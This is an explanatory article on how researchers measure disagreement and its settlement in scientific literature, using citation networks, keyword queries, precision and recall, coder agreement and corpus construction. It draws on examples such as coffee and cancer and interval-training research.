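# Measuring disagreement and its settlement in the scientific literature

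## What can be measured when scientists disagree in print

Measuring scientific disagreement is a branch of the quantitative study of science. Researchers collect the papers on a question and try to establish from their wording and references how much the authors disagree, who takes which side and whether the dispute is over. This approach is appealing partly because a contested question can draw hundreds of studies over several decades, and specialists who know them well may still disagree about where the field stands.

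Whether coffee causes cancer is a good example because the answer changed. MacMahon and Yen (1981), in *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas*, reported a strong association between coffee and pancreatic cancer in both sexes. Compared with people who drank none, the risk was 1.8 times as high for people who drank up to two cups a day and 2.7 times as high for those who drank three or more. Adjusting for cigarette smoking made no difference. They wrote that if coffee was the cause, it might account for a substantial share of the pancreatic cancer in the United States.

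According to *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2018), from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC classified coffee as "possibly carcinogenic" in 1991, on limited evidence about bladder cancer. In 2016, with nearly 500 studies of human populations available, it moved coffee to "not classifiable". Many of the early studies that found a link had not properly allowed for smoking, which is a major risk factor for bladder cancer and often goes with coffee drinking. By 2016, many studies had found no effect on cancers of the pancreas, breast or prostate, while the evidence on more than 20 other cancers was too thin for any conclusion. Whether coffee causes cancer was therefore a separate question for each type of cancer, and these questions were not all settled at the same time.

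### Citations and networks

A citation is a reference in one paper to another work. The sentence containing it, called a citing sentence (some authors say "citance"), holds information that the reference list lacks. Suppose one author writes, "Smith found more pancreatic cancer among coffee drinkers," and another writes, "Smith's result disappears after a proper correction for smoking." Both reference lists have the same entry for Smith, but only the second sentence is a critical citation, one that disputes, contradicts or faults the cited work.

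In a citation network of the papers on coffee and cancer, each paper is a point, and a line joins two points if one of the papers cites the other. Imagine there are only six papers. Lines connect A, B and C to one another and D, E and F to one another, and a single line connects C to D. Six of the seven lines then fall inside a trio. Each trio is a community, a group of papers that cite one another much more than they cite the rest. Real networks are far larger and their groups have less clear boundaries, so researchers use an algorithm to propose the groups. The lines do not show why A, B and C belong together. They may be the papers that found harm, the papers on rats, or the papers from one hospital.

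### Criticism, division, doubt and distance

Open criticism is the most obvious thing to look for, as in the invented sentence "Unlike Smith, we found no more pancreatic cancer among coffee drinkers than among other people." Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, call this paper-level disagreement, which occurs when one publication offers a finding or a view at least partly incompatible with another's. The term also covers cases where nobody is called wrong. For example, one team might forecast life expectancy on the assumption that coffee causes cancer, while another assumes it does not and contrasts its forecast with the first.

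An author can also note that a field is divided without taking a side. For example, the sentence "Researchers still disagree about whether coffee raises the risk of bladder cancer" might cite a review article that nobody disputes. Lamers and colleagues call this community-level disagreement, where "community" means the research field as a whole, not a community in a citation network. Such a sentence is evidence of a dispute, but treating it as a critical citation of the review would misidentify who disagrees with whom.

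The disagreement rate, the share of citing sentences that signal disagreement, depends on how a study defines disagreement. Xia, Ouellet and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Sentiment Reflects Multiscale Sociocultural Norms*, sorted 627,108 citing sentences from neuroscience and found 5.3% critical, 37.3% favourable and 57.4% neutral. They defined "critical" broadly, to include debate and contradiction, but also complaints about the limits of a method and remarks that many studies have examined one thing and very few another. Under that rule, "many studies have looked at filter coffee, but very few at instant" is critical, though it expresses no disagreement.

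The difficulty goes back to the first classifications made by hand. Nicolaisen recounts in *Citation Analysis* that in 1975 Moravcsik and Murugesan sorted 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They judged 41% of the references perfunctory, meaning that the paper could have done without them, and 14% negative. In the same year, Chubin and Moitra applied their own categories to 43 physics articles and put the negative share at 5%.

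Hedging is different from disagreement. "Coffee may raise the risk of pancreatic cancer" expresses doubt, but a careful author could write it while agreeing with every paper on the subject. Lamers and colleagues exclude hedges from their definition of disagreement for this reason. IARC found the evidence on more than 20 cancers inadequate, an uncertainty that a whole panel could share. Two epidemiologists who contradict each other about the pancreas, however, may both be quite sure of their conclusions. Words such as "may" and "possibly" are therefore a poor measure of controversy, even though they are easy to count.

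Groups that seldom cite each other can look like opposing camps in a citation network even if they don't disagree. Toxicologists who give coffee to rats and epidemiologists who follow coffee drinkers for twenty years, for example, may seldom cite one another because they have different methods to discuss. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, found that research communities were more segregated at the end of the period than at the beginning. It used modularity, a measure of how far a network's links fall inside communities, compared with chance. This finding alone doesn't show that HIV researchers had come to disagree more, because they may have specialised. A network can also hide a real dispute, since people often cite their opponents constantly, and a plain citation network represents an attack and an endorsement with the same kind of link.

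### What the printed record leaves out

All of this concerns what authors print, which only partly reflects what they believe and is also shaped by social ties. Xia and colleagues found that neuroscientists cite their past co-authors more favourably, and less critically, than they cite strangers. Among people who had not worked together, scholars with a high h-index were more critical of those with a lower one. (A scholar with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Pairs who would write a paper together within the next four years criticised each other 46.6% more than expected, against 1.2% for pairs who would not, and the criticism fell steeply once they had collaborated. Co-authors may hold back criticism out of tact, or they may have persuaded each other, and we cannot tell which from the citing sentences.

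Authors also cite papers to persuade readers. In *Science in Action*, the sociologist Latour (1987) describes a dispute over the hormone that triggers the release of growth hormone. Andrew Schally had published a structure for it, and Veber and colleagues then pointed out that the structure resembled part of haemoglobin, a blood protein and a common contaminant. Schally cited their paper and wrote that the significance of the observation remained to be established. A later author cited it as having shown that Schally's substance was a contaminant, which went further than Veber's text. The citations show how each author needed to present Veber's paper, but the record doesn't include what Schally privately thought of the resemblance.

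Some references hardly reflect a judgement. Nicolaisen describes a study in which almost 80% of misprints in references repeated earlier misprints, which suggests that authors copy references from one another's lists. Asking authors about their references does not solve the problem either. When Cano gave engineers a questionnaire based on the 1975 scheme, they described only 2% of their own references as negative. Engineers may disagree less than particle physicists, or people may be reluctant to call their own references negative. Nicolaisen raises the more basic objection that authors are partly unaware of why they cited one source and not another.

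Scientists also often reject work without saying so in print. A reader who thinks a coffee study is worthless can simply not cite it. Latour considered this worse than criticism, since a claim that nobody takes up cannot become a fact, however good it is. It also makes a lack of critical citations hard to interpret, because everyone may have accepted the paper or nobody may have noticed it.

### Settlement

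Settlement is the point after which a field treats a question as answered and stops contesting it. The idea owes much to Latour's black box, a term he took from engineers, who draw a box in place of a complicated device and attend only to its inputs and outputs. His example is the structure of DNA. In 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick could not tell whether DNA had two strands or three, or whether it was a helix at all. In 1985 a programmer in Paris was writing software to display DNA sequences, with the double helix built into thousands of lines of code, and had no reason to reopen that question.

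The wording of papers changes as a claim moves from dispute to acceptance, which makes settlement measurable in principle. While a claim is in dispute, authors report who made it, by what method and with what weaknesses. Once they accept it, Latour observes, they describe it more briefly. A five-page article becomes one sentence with a reference, such as "Guillemin and colleagues have determined the sequence". Later authors write only that they injected mice with the hormone, and eventually they drop the reference too. Nobody cites Lavoisier for the formula of water. Criticism of a settled claim therefore stops first, and citation stops later. An abandoned claim can leave much the same record, so telling the two apart requires checking whether later authors still rely on the claim.

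A settled claim can be false. While Watson was working on his model of DNA, he copied the chemical forms of the bases from textbooks, which all gave the same forms. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared his office, correctly told him that the textbooks were wrong. Settlement describes how a field behaves, and the field can reopen a settled question.

Whether a question looks settled can also depend on who is judging. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) searched citation networks for black boxes, or accepted facts, and listed among them that coffee does not cause cancer. IARC still classed coffee as possibly carcinogenic at the time, and in 2016 it found that the evidence allowed no overall conclusion, which is weaker than a finding of safety. Critics also complained that the networks did not separate positive citations from negative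 ones, and Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*. For coffee, at least, the mismatch may arise partly because researchers and the agency address different questions. Researchers can lose interest in a link well before an agency that must rule on every organ can exclude it.

### Precision, recall and agreement between coders

Researchers need to know how well their method finds what they are looking for. Suppose a corpus (the set of papers taken to make up the literature on a question) contains 1,000 citing sentences about coffee and cancer, and 50 of them express disagreement. A program flags 40 sentences, of which 30 do express disagreement.

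- Precision is the share of flagged items that are right: 30 out of 40, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of right items that the program flagged: 30 out of 50, or 60%.

The program classified 97% of the sentences correctly, with 10 false alarms and 20 misses. Because disagreement is rare in print, a program that never flagged anything would still score 95%. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless for judging how well a program detects something rare.

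Precision and recall also make it possible to correct the program's raw disagreement rate, which is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Multiplying that rate by precision and dividing by recall gives the true rate, 4% × 0.75 / 0.60 = 5%. The correction works only if both figures hold for the sentences in question, and they may change over time. If authors twenty years later disagree just as often but in new words, the program might catch only 20 of the 50 disagreements instead of 30, with the same 10 false alarms. The raw rate would then drop to 3%, and someone who plotted it would wrongly conclude that disagreement had declined.

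Both figures depend on human judgement about which sentences express disagreement, and people judge differently. The usual check is to have two coders label the same sentences independently, but the percentage on which they agree can make the labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose each coder marks 10 sentences out of 100 as disagreement, and only 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, which makes 90% agreement, yet they agree on only a third of the 15 sentences that at least one of them marked. Two coders who each marked 10 sentences at random would agree 82% of the time on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978), in *Variation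 of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, were already testing whether their classification was reproducible, and Lamers and colleagues' coders agreed on 85.5% of the sentences they read.

### The order of the work

Researchers studying a dispute first choose which papers to include. Work on coffee and the pancreas is a different literature from work on coffee and the bladder, and combining them may show a dispute that neither contains. The researchers next measure criticism in the citing sentences. Heavy criticism does not reveal which side is winning, so they also record whether each paper's stance is for, against, mixed or none, and count the papers in each group. They then use the citation network to find the camps, and the stances help show whether a community is a side in the argument or merely a specialty. They follow the camps over successive periods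 as they grow, split, merge or die out. Only then can they try to date the settlement, and they need enough later papers to distinguish a question the field has answered from one it has dropped.

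## Choosing the question and collecting the papers

Before collecting papers, researchers need to state their question as a proposition that a paper can affirm or deny, such as "Drinking coffee causes pancreatic cancer." A paper cannot agree or disagree with a topic like "coffee and cancer." The proposition also determines which papers belong in the corpus.

A corpus of papers on the topic of coffee and cancer mixes separate questions about each type of cancer. It also includes many papers that take no side, such as trials of whether coffee helps patients recover from bowel surgery. Citing sentences from these papers lower the disagreement rate even though they are irrelevant to the dispute.

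The wording of the proposition matters too. An epidemiologist who thinks smoking explains MacMahon and Yen's result could affirm "coffee drinkers get more pancreatic cancer" and deny "coffee causes pancreatic cancer". *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) studied a very specific belief about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. The English-language papers on this belief in PubMed, an index of medical literature, formed a network of 242 papers and 675 citations, which is small enough to read. Even this proposition combines two claims. An author could accept that the protein is there but doubt that it does harm, so anyone counting stances would do better to separate them.

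### Searching by keyword and following citations

Researchers usually find the papers with a keyword search. For sunlight and cancer, Shwed and Bearman searched for papers with at least one term from a list including "solar" and "tanning" and at least one from a list including "cancer" and "melanoma". A search like this matches words regardless of how a paper relates them. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) say it works well for sunlight and cancer because nobody is likely to study whether cancer causes ultraviolet radiation. But their own search for research on the children of same-sex parents also returned twin studies, which compare same-sex siblings.

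A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. The alternative is to begin with a core set of relevant papers and add the works they cite and the works that cite them. van Eck and Waltman (2014), in *CitNetExplorer*, combined the two methods to collect the literature on detecting communities in networks from about 1.8 million publications in physics and multidisciplinary journals:

1. They searched titles for "community detection" and close variants, and got 113 papers. One was about marine microbes.
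2. They removed seven papers that had no citation link to the main group, which left 106.
3. Some important early papers were missing, so they added 33 works that at least ten of the 106 cited.
4. They removed six of the resulting 139 by hand, because these dealt with networks but not specifically with communities.
5. They added 439 papers that each cited at least four of the remaining 133.

The final corpus had 572 papers, about five times as many as the title search found. It also contained some review articles on other subjects. Reviews cite so many papers, and so many papers cite them, that they easily pass a threshold of four links.

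Step 2 assumes that a paper without links to the rest is irrelevant, which is risky in a dispute because one side may ignore the other. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* describes such a case, which Trinquart and colleagues found in the literature on dietary salt. Papers supporting and disputing the benefits of eating less salt formed two almost separate lines of scholarship, which relied on different evidence. Following citations from one side's papers might turn up few of the other side's, and pruning unconnected papers could then delete those few. The core set should therefore include papers from every known side.

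*BibliZap*, a March 2026 evaluation of an automated tool for following citations, measured how much the tool adds to a keyword search. The test used 66 systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question, and treated the studies each review included as the full list of relevant papers. PubMed searches alone found 75% of them on average. Following citations from the papers already found raised this to 97%, but also raised the median number of records to screen from 1,889 to 8,422. When the researchers stopped reading the PubMed results at the first relevant paper and followed citations from it alone, they found 75% of the relevant papers. They found 90% when they started from three.

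### Checking the search

Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and found only one that mentioned checking its search against known papers (*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*).

Precision is easier to estimate than recall, because it only requires reading a random sample of the results. Suppose a search on coffee and pancreatic cancer returns 2,000 records, and 30 of 100 randomly chosen records are relevant. Precision is then about 30%, and the search has found about 600 relevant papers. With a sample this small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, which would mean 440 to 790 relevant papers.

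Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the papers the search missed. Lagisz and colleagues recommend a benchmark set, a collection of papers already known to be relevant. Researchers should assemble it before they write the search, using sources other than the databases they plan to search, such as earlier reviews and experts' recommendations. Suppose the benchmark for coffee has 40 papers. The researchers look each one up by its DOI, the permanent identifier that most recent articles carry, and find that the database holds 36. Their search returns 27 of those 36, so its recall is 75%. If the search found 600 relevant papers in total, the database probably holds about 800. Recall against all 40 benchmark papers is 68%, and rewording the search won't find the four the database lacks.

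They can then read the nine missed papers, add the missing terms and search again. *CiteSource* describes software for comparing searches. In its worked example, a second version of a search found three benchmark papers that the first had missed.

With a benchmark of only 36 papers, the true recall could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Lagisz and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm that a benchmark represents the whole literature. A benchmark taken from one side's review article may be a poor measure of how well the search finds the other side's papers.

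In a dispute, it helps to calculate recall separately for each side. Suppose 20 of the 36 papers report harm and 16 report none, and the search finds 18 of the first group but only 9 of the second. This could easily happen, since a study of twenty foods and drinks may name only the harmful ones in its abstract. Recall is then 90% for one side and 56% for the other. At those rates, if the literature were evenly split, about 62% of the papers found would report harm.

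### What the databases leave out

Most researchers get their records from Web of Science or Scopus, which are subscription databases, or from OpenAlex, which is free. Van Eck and Waltman note that Web of Science and Scopus cover few books, so a book often appears in the network only because articles cite it. The database then lacks the book's own references, so an author who answers critics in a book will seem never to have replied.

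When an article cites something that OpenAlex does not index, OpenAlex drops the reference, while Web of Science and Scopus keep a bare entry for it. The review *OpenAlex* (2025) reports that, for 16.8 million recent publications in all three databases, OpenAlex has 586 million references, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million. For references to works inside the database, OpenAlex does about as well as the others. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) cites studies that found it covered more open-access journals and more African publications than either competitor.

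The same work may appear as a preprint, which its authors post online without waiting for a journal, and also as a conference paper and a journal article. Treating these as three papers counts one study three times and splits its citations among them, while keeping only the journal version may date the work a year or two late. Leaving out preprints and conference papers altogether would remove much of computer science, and in AI safety a good deal of the argument is in preprints and blog posts.

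English dominates the databases. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared about 5.9 million articles and reviews in both Web of Science and OpenAlex, and about 99% were in English. This figure understates the share of other languages, particularly in OpenAlex, because it excludes records found in only one database. The language labels can also be wrong. Chinese was the fifth most common language according to Web of Science, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the same records as Chinese. Researchers who filter by language may therefore lose papers they meant to keep.

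Even when the database holds both papers, the link between them can be missing. Van Eck and Waltman's software first tries to match a reference by DOI. If there is none, the first author's name, the year, the volume and the page number must all match, so one mistyped page number loses the citation. Variant spellings also make one cited work appear as several. When *Across established non-invasive neuromodulation and emerging deep-targeting strategies*, an October 2026 study of brain stimulation research, merged the variants in four literatures, the number of distinct references fell by between 22.5% and 41.4%.

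These databases supply reference lists, but measuring criticism also requires the citing sentences, which are in the full text. Many publishers require a subscription to read it, and that may not include permission to download thousands of articles for analysis. Researchers often use open-access papers or one publisher's journals instead. A disagreement rate from such a sample may not hold for the whole literature, since journals differ in how much criticism they print.

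### A test on interval training

*Mapping five decades of high-intensity interval training research (1977–2026)*, published in October 2026 by Çelik, Aksoy and colleagues, shows how much these choices matter. High-intensity interval training is exercise that alternates hard bursts with recovery. The team searched Web of Science, Scopus and PubMed in March 2026, using the same seven phrases in each, and found 18,578 records. Removing duplicates left 8,365. The team then excluded 1,224, mostly review articles, and kept 7,141 research articles in English.

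| Database | Articles | Share of the 7,141 | In no other database's results | Articles exported with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus | 6,725 | 94% | 1,267 | 6,640 |
| PubMed | 5,136 | 72% | 166 | 0 |
| Web of Science | 5,115 | 72% | 171 | 5,112 |

Of the articles, 4,298 (60%) appeared in all three searches. Anyone who had used only PubMed would have missed more than a quarter of the corpus. They also could not have built a citation network, because the PubMed export contained no references.

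The choice of database hardly affected the broad picture, since at least 19 of the 20 most common keywords were the same whichever one the researchers used. The finer structure was less stable. When they grouped keywords into themes, they got five themes from the 100 most common keywords, seven from 200 and eight from 300. Adding the databases' own subject terms to the authors' keywords reduced the number to three. This is worrying for anyone studying a dispute, because opposed camps are part of the finer structure.

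Including reviews enlarged the corpus to 8,074 papers and raised the number found only through PubMed from 166 to 876. Much of that increase may have occurred because the original searches limited Web of Science and Scopus to articles but did not limit PubMed in the same way. Reviews are awkward to handle in any dispute because they often state a side more plainly than the studies do, but rest on evidence that the corpus already contains.

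One stray record can also change when a literature appears to begin. An earlier version of the corpus started in 1967 because it included a botanical paper, and without that paper the literature starts in 1977. Çelik and colleagues did not record what the articles concluded, so we cannot tell from their figures whether any database favours one side of an argument.

### The citation window

Researchers who want to track how a dispute changes have to divide the corpus into citation windows, which are spans of years whose papers they analyse together. If the windows are too short, a paper and the paper it answers fall into different ones, and the analysis loses the link between them. Windows that are too long make a dispute that ended years ago look current.

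adams and Light set the width by citation age, the publication year of the citing paper minus that of the cited work. Suppose the papers from 2000 cite seven works, which were 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 12 and 40 years old. The median age is 6, so the window would run from about 1994 to 2000. The mean is over 10, because of a single classic. adams and Light recalculated the median over time, so their windows changed width as citing habits changed, whereas *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* used four years throughout. A fixed width is simpler, but it will cut off more of the exchanges in a period when authors reach further back.

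*The Time Dimension of Science* (2017) distinguishes this backward-looking measure from a forward-looking one, which starts from the cited works and tracks how long after publication their citations arrive. The backward measure suits the purpose better because it shows which literature authors were drawing on at the time. The forward measure is also incomplete for recent papers, whose citations are still to come.

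Windows with few papers give unstable results. If a window has 20 citing sentences, one more critical sentence among them can double the disagreement rate from 5% to 10%. Small networks have the same problem. In the six-paper coffee network described earlier, one more citation between the two trios would lower modularity from about 0.36 to 0.25, while in a network of thousands of links it would make no visible difference. Adams and Light left out papers from before 1970 because a handful of them could swing the results.

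The latest period can also have few papers. The number of articles in the interval training corpus falls from 898 in 2025 to 247 in 2026 only because the searches took place in March. To avoid periods with few papers, Çelik and colleagues chose three with similar numbers (1977–2019, 2020–2022 and 2023–2026) and found nine, ten and seven themes. Moving the boundaries one year earlier gave nine, nine and eight themes in the same corpus.

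## Finding disagreement by its wording

The simplest way to find disagreement in a corpus is to search the citing sentences for words that scientists use when they disagree. Lamers and colleagues searched 145 million citing sentences in 4.8 million English-language articles published by Elsevier from 1998 to 2016. These words also have other uses. "Conflict", for example, may refer to a clash between two papers or to a war, and a word search returns both. The team therefore spent most of their effort finding phrases that are rarely used in other ways.

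### From words to queries

The researchers began with 13 signal terms, words or stems that suggest disagreement: "challenge", "conflict", "contradict", "contrary", "contrast", "controvers*", "debat*", "differ", "disagree", "disprov*", "no consensus", "questionable" and "refut*". The asterisk stands for any ending, so "controvers*" finds both "controversy" and "controversial". They took candidate terms from earlier studies and thesauruses, read the sentences these retrieved, and wrote exceptions for the false alarms they noticed. The search skips negations such as "no conflict", and it skips "disagree" in sentences that mention a scale, because survey researchers often ask people whether they "strongly disagree". Even with these exceptions, the signal terms matched about 3% of all citing sentences, and "differ" and "contrast" accounted for about 70% of the matches.

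To narrow the results, the team added filter terms, which name the kinds of thing that scientists disagree about. There were four sets:

- studies: "study", "literature", "analysis", "report", "earlier work" and similar terms
- ideas: "idea", "theory", "assumption", "hypothesis"
- methods: "model", "method", "approach", "technique"
- results: "result", "finding", "outcome", "evidence", "data", "conclusion", "observation"

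A filter term had to be in the same sentence as the signal term, with no more than four words between them. Combining the 13 signal terms with four sets of filter terms gives 52 queries, and searching for each signal term alone adds 13, for a total of 65.

To test each query, two of the paper's seven authors, chosen at random each time, independently read 50 random sentences from the results (40 for one rare query) and marked each as a valid or invalid instance of disagreement. They saw only the sentence. They accepted "These observations are rather in contradiction with Smith et al.'s", for example, but rejected a sentence about conflicting results within a single study. The filter terms sometimes failed, as when "challenge" next to "model" retrieved a sentence about the human challenge model, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

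A sentence counted as valid only if both coders accepted it, and 62% of sentences did. Average validity was 95% for the "no consensus" queries, 89% for "controvers*" and 82% for "debat*". For "contrast" alone it was 20%, but this rose to 80% when a word from the ideas set was nearby. The team kept the 23 queries that reached 80%. These included all five queries for "no consensus" and all five for "controvers*", but none for "differ", "challenge" or "refut*".

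A reviewer objected that other coders might have judged the sentences differently. Lamers and colleagues replied that they had worked out the criteria together and rotated the pairs of coders, and that Cohen's kappa was 0.66. They also published the labelled sentences so that others could check them. The kappa shows that seven people who had agreed on the rules applied them fairly consistently, but it can't show that outsiders would label the sentences the same way. Even within the team, coders agreed on only 64% of the sentences containing "questionable".

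### Correcting a raw count

The 23 queries returned 455,625 sentences, or 0.31% of the total. This raw count includes false alarms and omits disagreements the queries missed. Multiplying a query's count by the share of sampled sentences that coders accepted corrects for the false alarms. For example, the query for "contrast" near an ideas word returned 7,774 sentences, according to Lamers and colleagues. The coders accepted 40 of the 50 sentences in their sample (80%), so the best estimate is 7,774 × 0.80, or about 6,200 real disagreements.

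An estimate from a sample of 50 sentences is quite uncertain. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.057. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from 69% to 91%, which means between 5,400 and 7,100 real disagreements. Reading 200 sentences instead of 50 would halve the standard error.

Chance therefore also affects which queries are kept. A query with a true precision of 75% would still have reached 40 out of 50 about a quarter of the time.

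By the same calculation, the 80% cut discards many sentences that do express disagreement. "Contrast" alone returned 1,257,866 sentences. At 20% precision, about 250,000 of them express disagreement, with a plausible range of about 110,000 to 390,000. Some of these also contain a phrase that passed the cut, but if most do not, adding them would raise the overall rate from 0.31% to nearly 0.5%. The search would then also return about a million more false positives.

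Lamers and colleagues chose precision over recall and acknowledge that their method finds only a fraction of the disagreements in print. Measuring recall would require reading a random sample of the sentences that the queries did not return. If one sentence in 200 expresses disagreement, a thousand sentences would contain about five. In an early version of the paper, the team called disagreement relatively rare, but they removed the claim after a reviewer pointed out that a method built for precision will make disagreement look rare.

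The reviewers also noticed that the filter sets lacked obvious words, such as "research", "investigation", "concept" and "claim". The team added a sentence about this to the limitations but did not rerun the analysis. Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, had tried to extend a word list automatically. They started with 61 words that signal uncertainty or conflict and used word2vec, software that places words near each other if they occur in similar contexts. For "inconsistent", it suggested "contradicting" and "discrepant", but also "consistent" and "encouraging", since opposites often occur in the same contexts. Two judges both accepted 151 of the 393 candidates, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.43.

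### Differences between fields

To compare fields, Lamers and colleagues used the 3.9 million papers from 2000 to 2015 that they could match to a citation-based classification. They also repeated the analysis with a 70% cutoff, which added 13 queries.

| Field | Rate, 80% cut | Rate, 70% cut | Yearly change, in percentage points (80% cut) | Rate when citing others' work, relative to own (80% cut) |
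|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% | 0.78% | −0.0033 | 1.6 times |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% | 0.50% | +0.0017 | 2.5 times |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% | 0.36% | +0.0018 | 1.9 times |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% | 0.20% | −0.0045 | 2.2 times |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% | 0.15% | −0.0019 | 2.2 times |

The last column checks the method. Authors seldom dispute their own earlier papers, so a valid measure should show less disagreement when they cite themselves. Overall, the rate of disagreement was 2.4 times as high for citations of other people's work. If the queries had mostly picked up irrelevant uses of the words, the ratio would probably have been close to one.

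The team called the results robust because both cuts put the fields in the same order, but the size of the differences depends on the cut. The rate in the social sciences is about ten times that in mathematics and computer science with the 80% cut, and about five times with the 70% cut. In mathematics and computer science, the looser cut also reduced the self-citation ratio from 2.2 to 1.3, which suggests that many of the added sentences there do not express disagreement. Several of the added queries are built on "disprov*" and "refut*", terms that mathematicians use in their ordinary work.

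False alarms alone probably don't explain the gaps. Even if precision were only 65% in the social sciences and 95% in the physical sciences, the corrected rates would be 0.40% and 0.14%, so the social sciences' rate would still be almost three times as high. Recall is the bigger problem, because nobody knows how it varies between fields. A physicist who doubts a measurement may write that the new value differs from the old one by three standard deviations, and none of the surviving queries includes "differ". A historian is more likely to call the question controversial, so the two fields could disagree equally often and still have very different measured rates.

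The researchers also divided the corpus into 817 smaller fields. Disagreement was high in work on the distant past, such as palaeontology, and above average in astronomy. In mathematics and computer science, the highest rate was in transport research, which draws on management and other social sciences. Lamers and colleagues suggest that where researchers can't easily run experiments, they have to argue over limited evidence. This is plausible, but differences in vocabulary between fields may also affect the rates. "Debat*" is especially common in the life and earth sciences, and it is one of the stems for which the method works best.

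### Changes over time

Across all fields, the rate of disagreement hardly changed between 2000 and 2015. It fell most in the physical sciences and engineering, by 35%, from one citing sentence in 529 to one in 809. It also fell by 24% in mathematics and computer science and by 5% in the social sciences, but rose slightly in the other two fields.

The team argued that these changes were real because no single query accounted for them. In the social sciences, for example, authors used words matching "debat*" more often even as the overall rate fell slightly. This makes it less likely that one word going out of fashion produced the trend. But the validation samples mixed sentences from all years, so they can't show whether precision changed over time, and the team did not measure recall.

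Anyone extending such a series to the present has to deal with text written by language models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed the citing sentences one at a time. They gave six models the sentences on either side and asked them to write a replacement with real references. Another model then labelled the original and the replacement as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Human authors wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the six models. The models replaced a contrasting citation with another contrasting one in only 35% to 51% of cases. Giving one of the models, GPT-5.1, access to web search made almost no difference.

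If half the citing sentences in such a corpus came from a model whose citations were contrasting 14% of the time, the share of contrasting citations would fall from 19% to 16.5% even if nobody's opinions had changed. The effect in real papers may be smaller, because authors tell a model what they want to say and edit the result, and the six models are older than those in use now. The human figure of 19% is high partly because Liu and colleagues counted as contrasting any citation of a competing approach or baseline that a paper improves upon. By comparison, the rate for mathematics and computer science under the phrase method was 0.06%.

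### Words that mean something else

The method performs worst where disagreement is the subject of the research. Political scientists study debates and conflicts, so their papers often contain the signal terms. The team excluded "public debate" and "parliamentary debate", but the search still flagged a sentence containing "even less room for debate within the party". It also picked up papers on presidential debates. When a reviewer checked the sentences from the journal *Electoral Studies*, 37% were false positives. Lamers and colleagues conceded that readers should treat results for small fields with caution. They noted that "presidential debates" would be easy to exclude, but they kept the queries unchanged so that the published results would match the ones they had validated.

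In mathematics, "disprove" usually describes a task. A mathematician who disproves a conjecture may have no quarrel with the person who proposed it, since conjectures are put forward to be proved or disproved. One of the listed false alarms is a sentence about techniques "typically used to confirm or disprove an a priori hypothesized model".

Such errors tend to cancel out less in rankings of individual papers than in a corpus of millions. Of the ten papers with the most flagged sentences, seven were about debates, controversies or conflicts. A study of university students' views on classroom debates tied for first, with 27 of the 50 sentences citing it flagged. It tied with a review of how to identify meteorite craters, which does discuss many disputed claims but had only 27 of 400 citing sentences flagged.

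The list of papers cited most often in flagged sentences is much better. Six of the ten concern the North China Craton, an ancient block of the earth's crust. Some geologists think its eastern and western parts collided about 1.85 billion years ago, and others think they collided about 2.5 billion years ago. The method found this dispute without using any geological knowledge. But the list also includes a geology paper by Pierre Debat and colleagues, because his surname was mistaken for "debate" in the search, which flagged 45 of the 50 sentences that cited him.

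Even a correct flag does not show whom the author disagrees with. Another paper on the list questioned global signal regression, a step in processing brain scans. Many later authors followed its advice and cited it to explain that they had left the step out because it was controversial. A reviewer of Lamers and colleagues raised the same problem with sentences that report community-level disagreement.

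The team replied that it wanted to estimate the total amount of disagreement in a field, and that such sentences are useful evidence for this. It also changed its wording from papers that "received" disagreement to papers cited in the context of disagreement. This answers the objection for estimating totals, but not for identifying who opposes whom, because "controvers*" and "debat*" account for up to two-thirds of the hits and authors often use these terms to describe a divided field.

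### Counting hedges instead

Other researchers have counted hedges, which express doubt rather than disagreement. Small, Boyack and Klavans (2019), in *Citations and certainty*, calculated a hedging rate, the share of a paper's citing sentences that contain "may", "could" or "might". They covered about a million biomedical papers with at least ten citing sentences each. Papers with fewer citing sentences had higher hedging rates, and citing authors hedged more in the early years after a paper came out.

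Some of the hedged sentences support the paper they cite. One says that pain after an amputation "could be due to" a mismatch between the brain's commands and the feedback it receives, and adds that this agrees with the model in the cited paper.

The hedging rate also depends on the kind of work cited. *Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts* (Small, 2018) found that hedging words were typical of citations to papers that do not describe methods. Among the thousand most cited biomedical papers, "may" appeared in roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of the sentences citing a method and 3.5% to 4.5% of those citing other work. If a field began to cite more methods, its hedging rate would fall even if its disputes continued.

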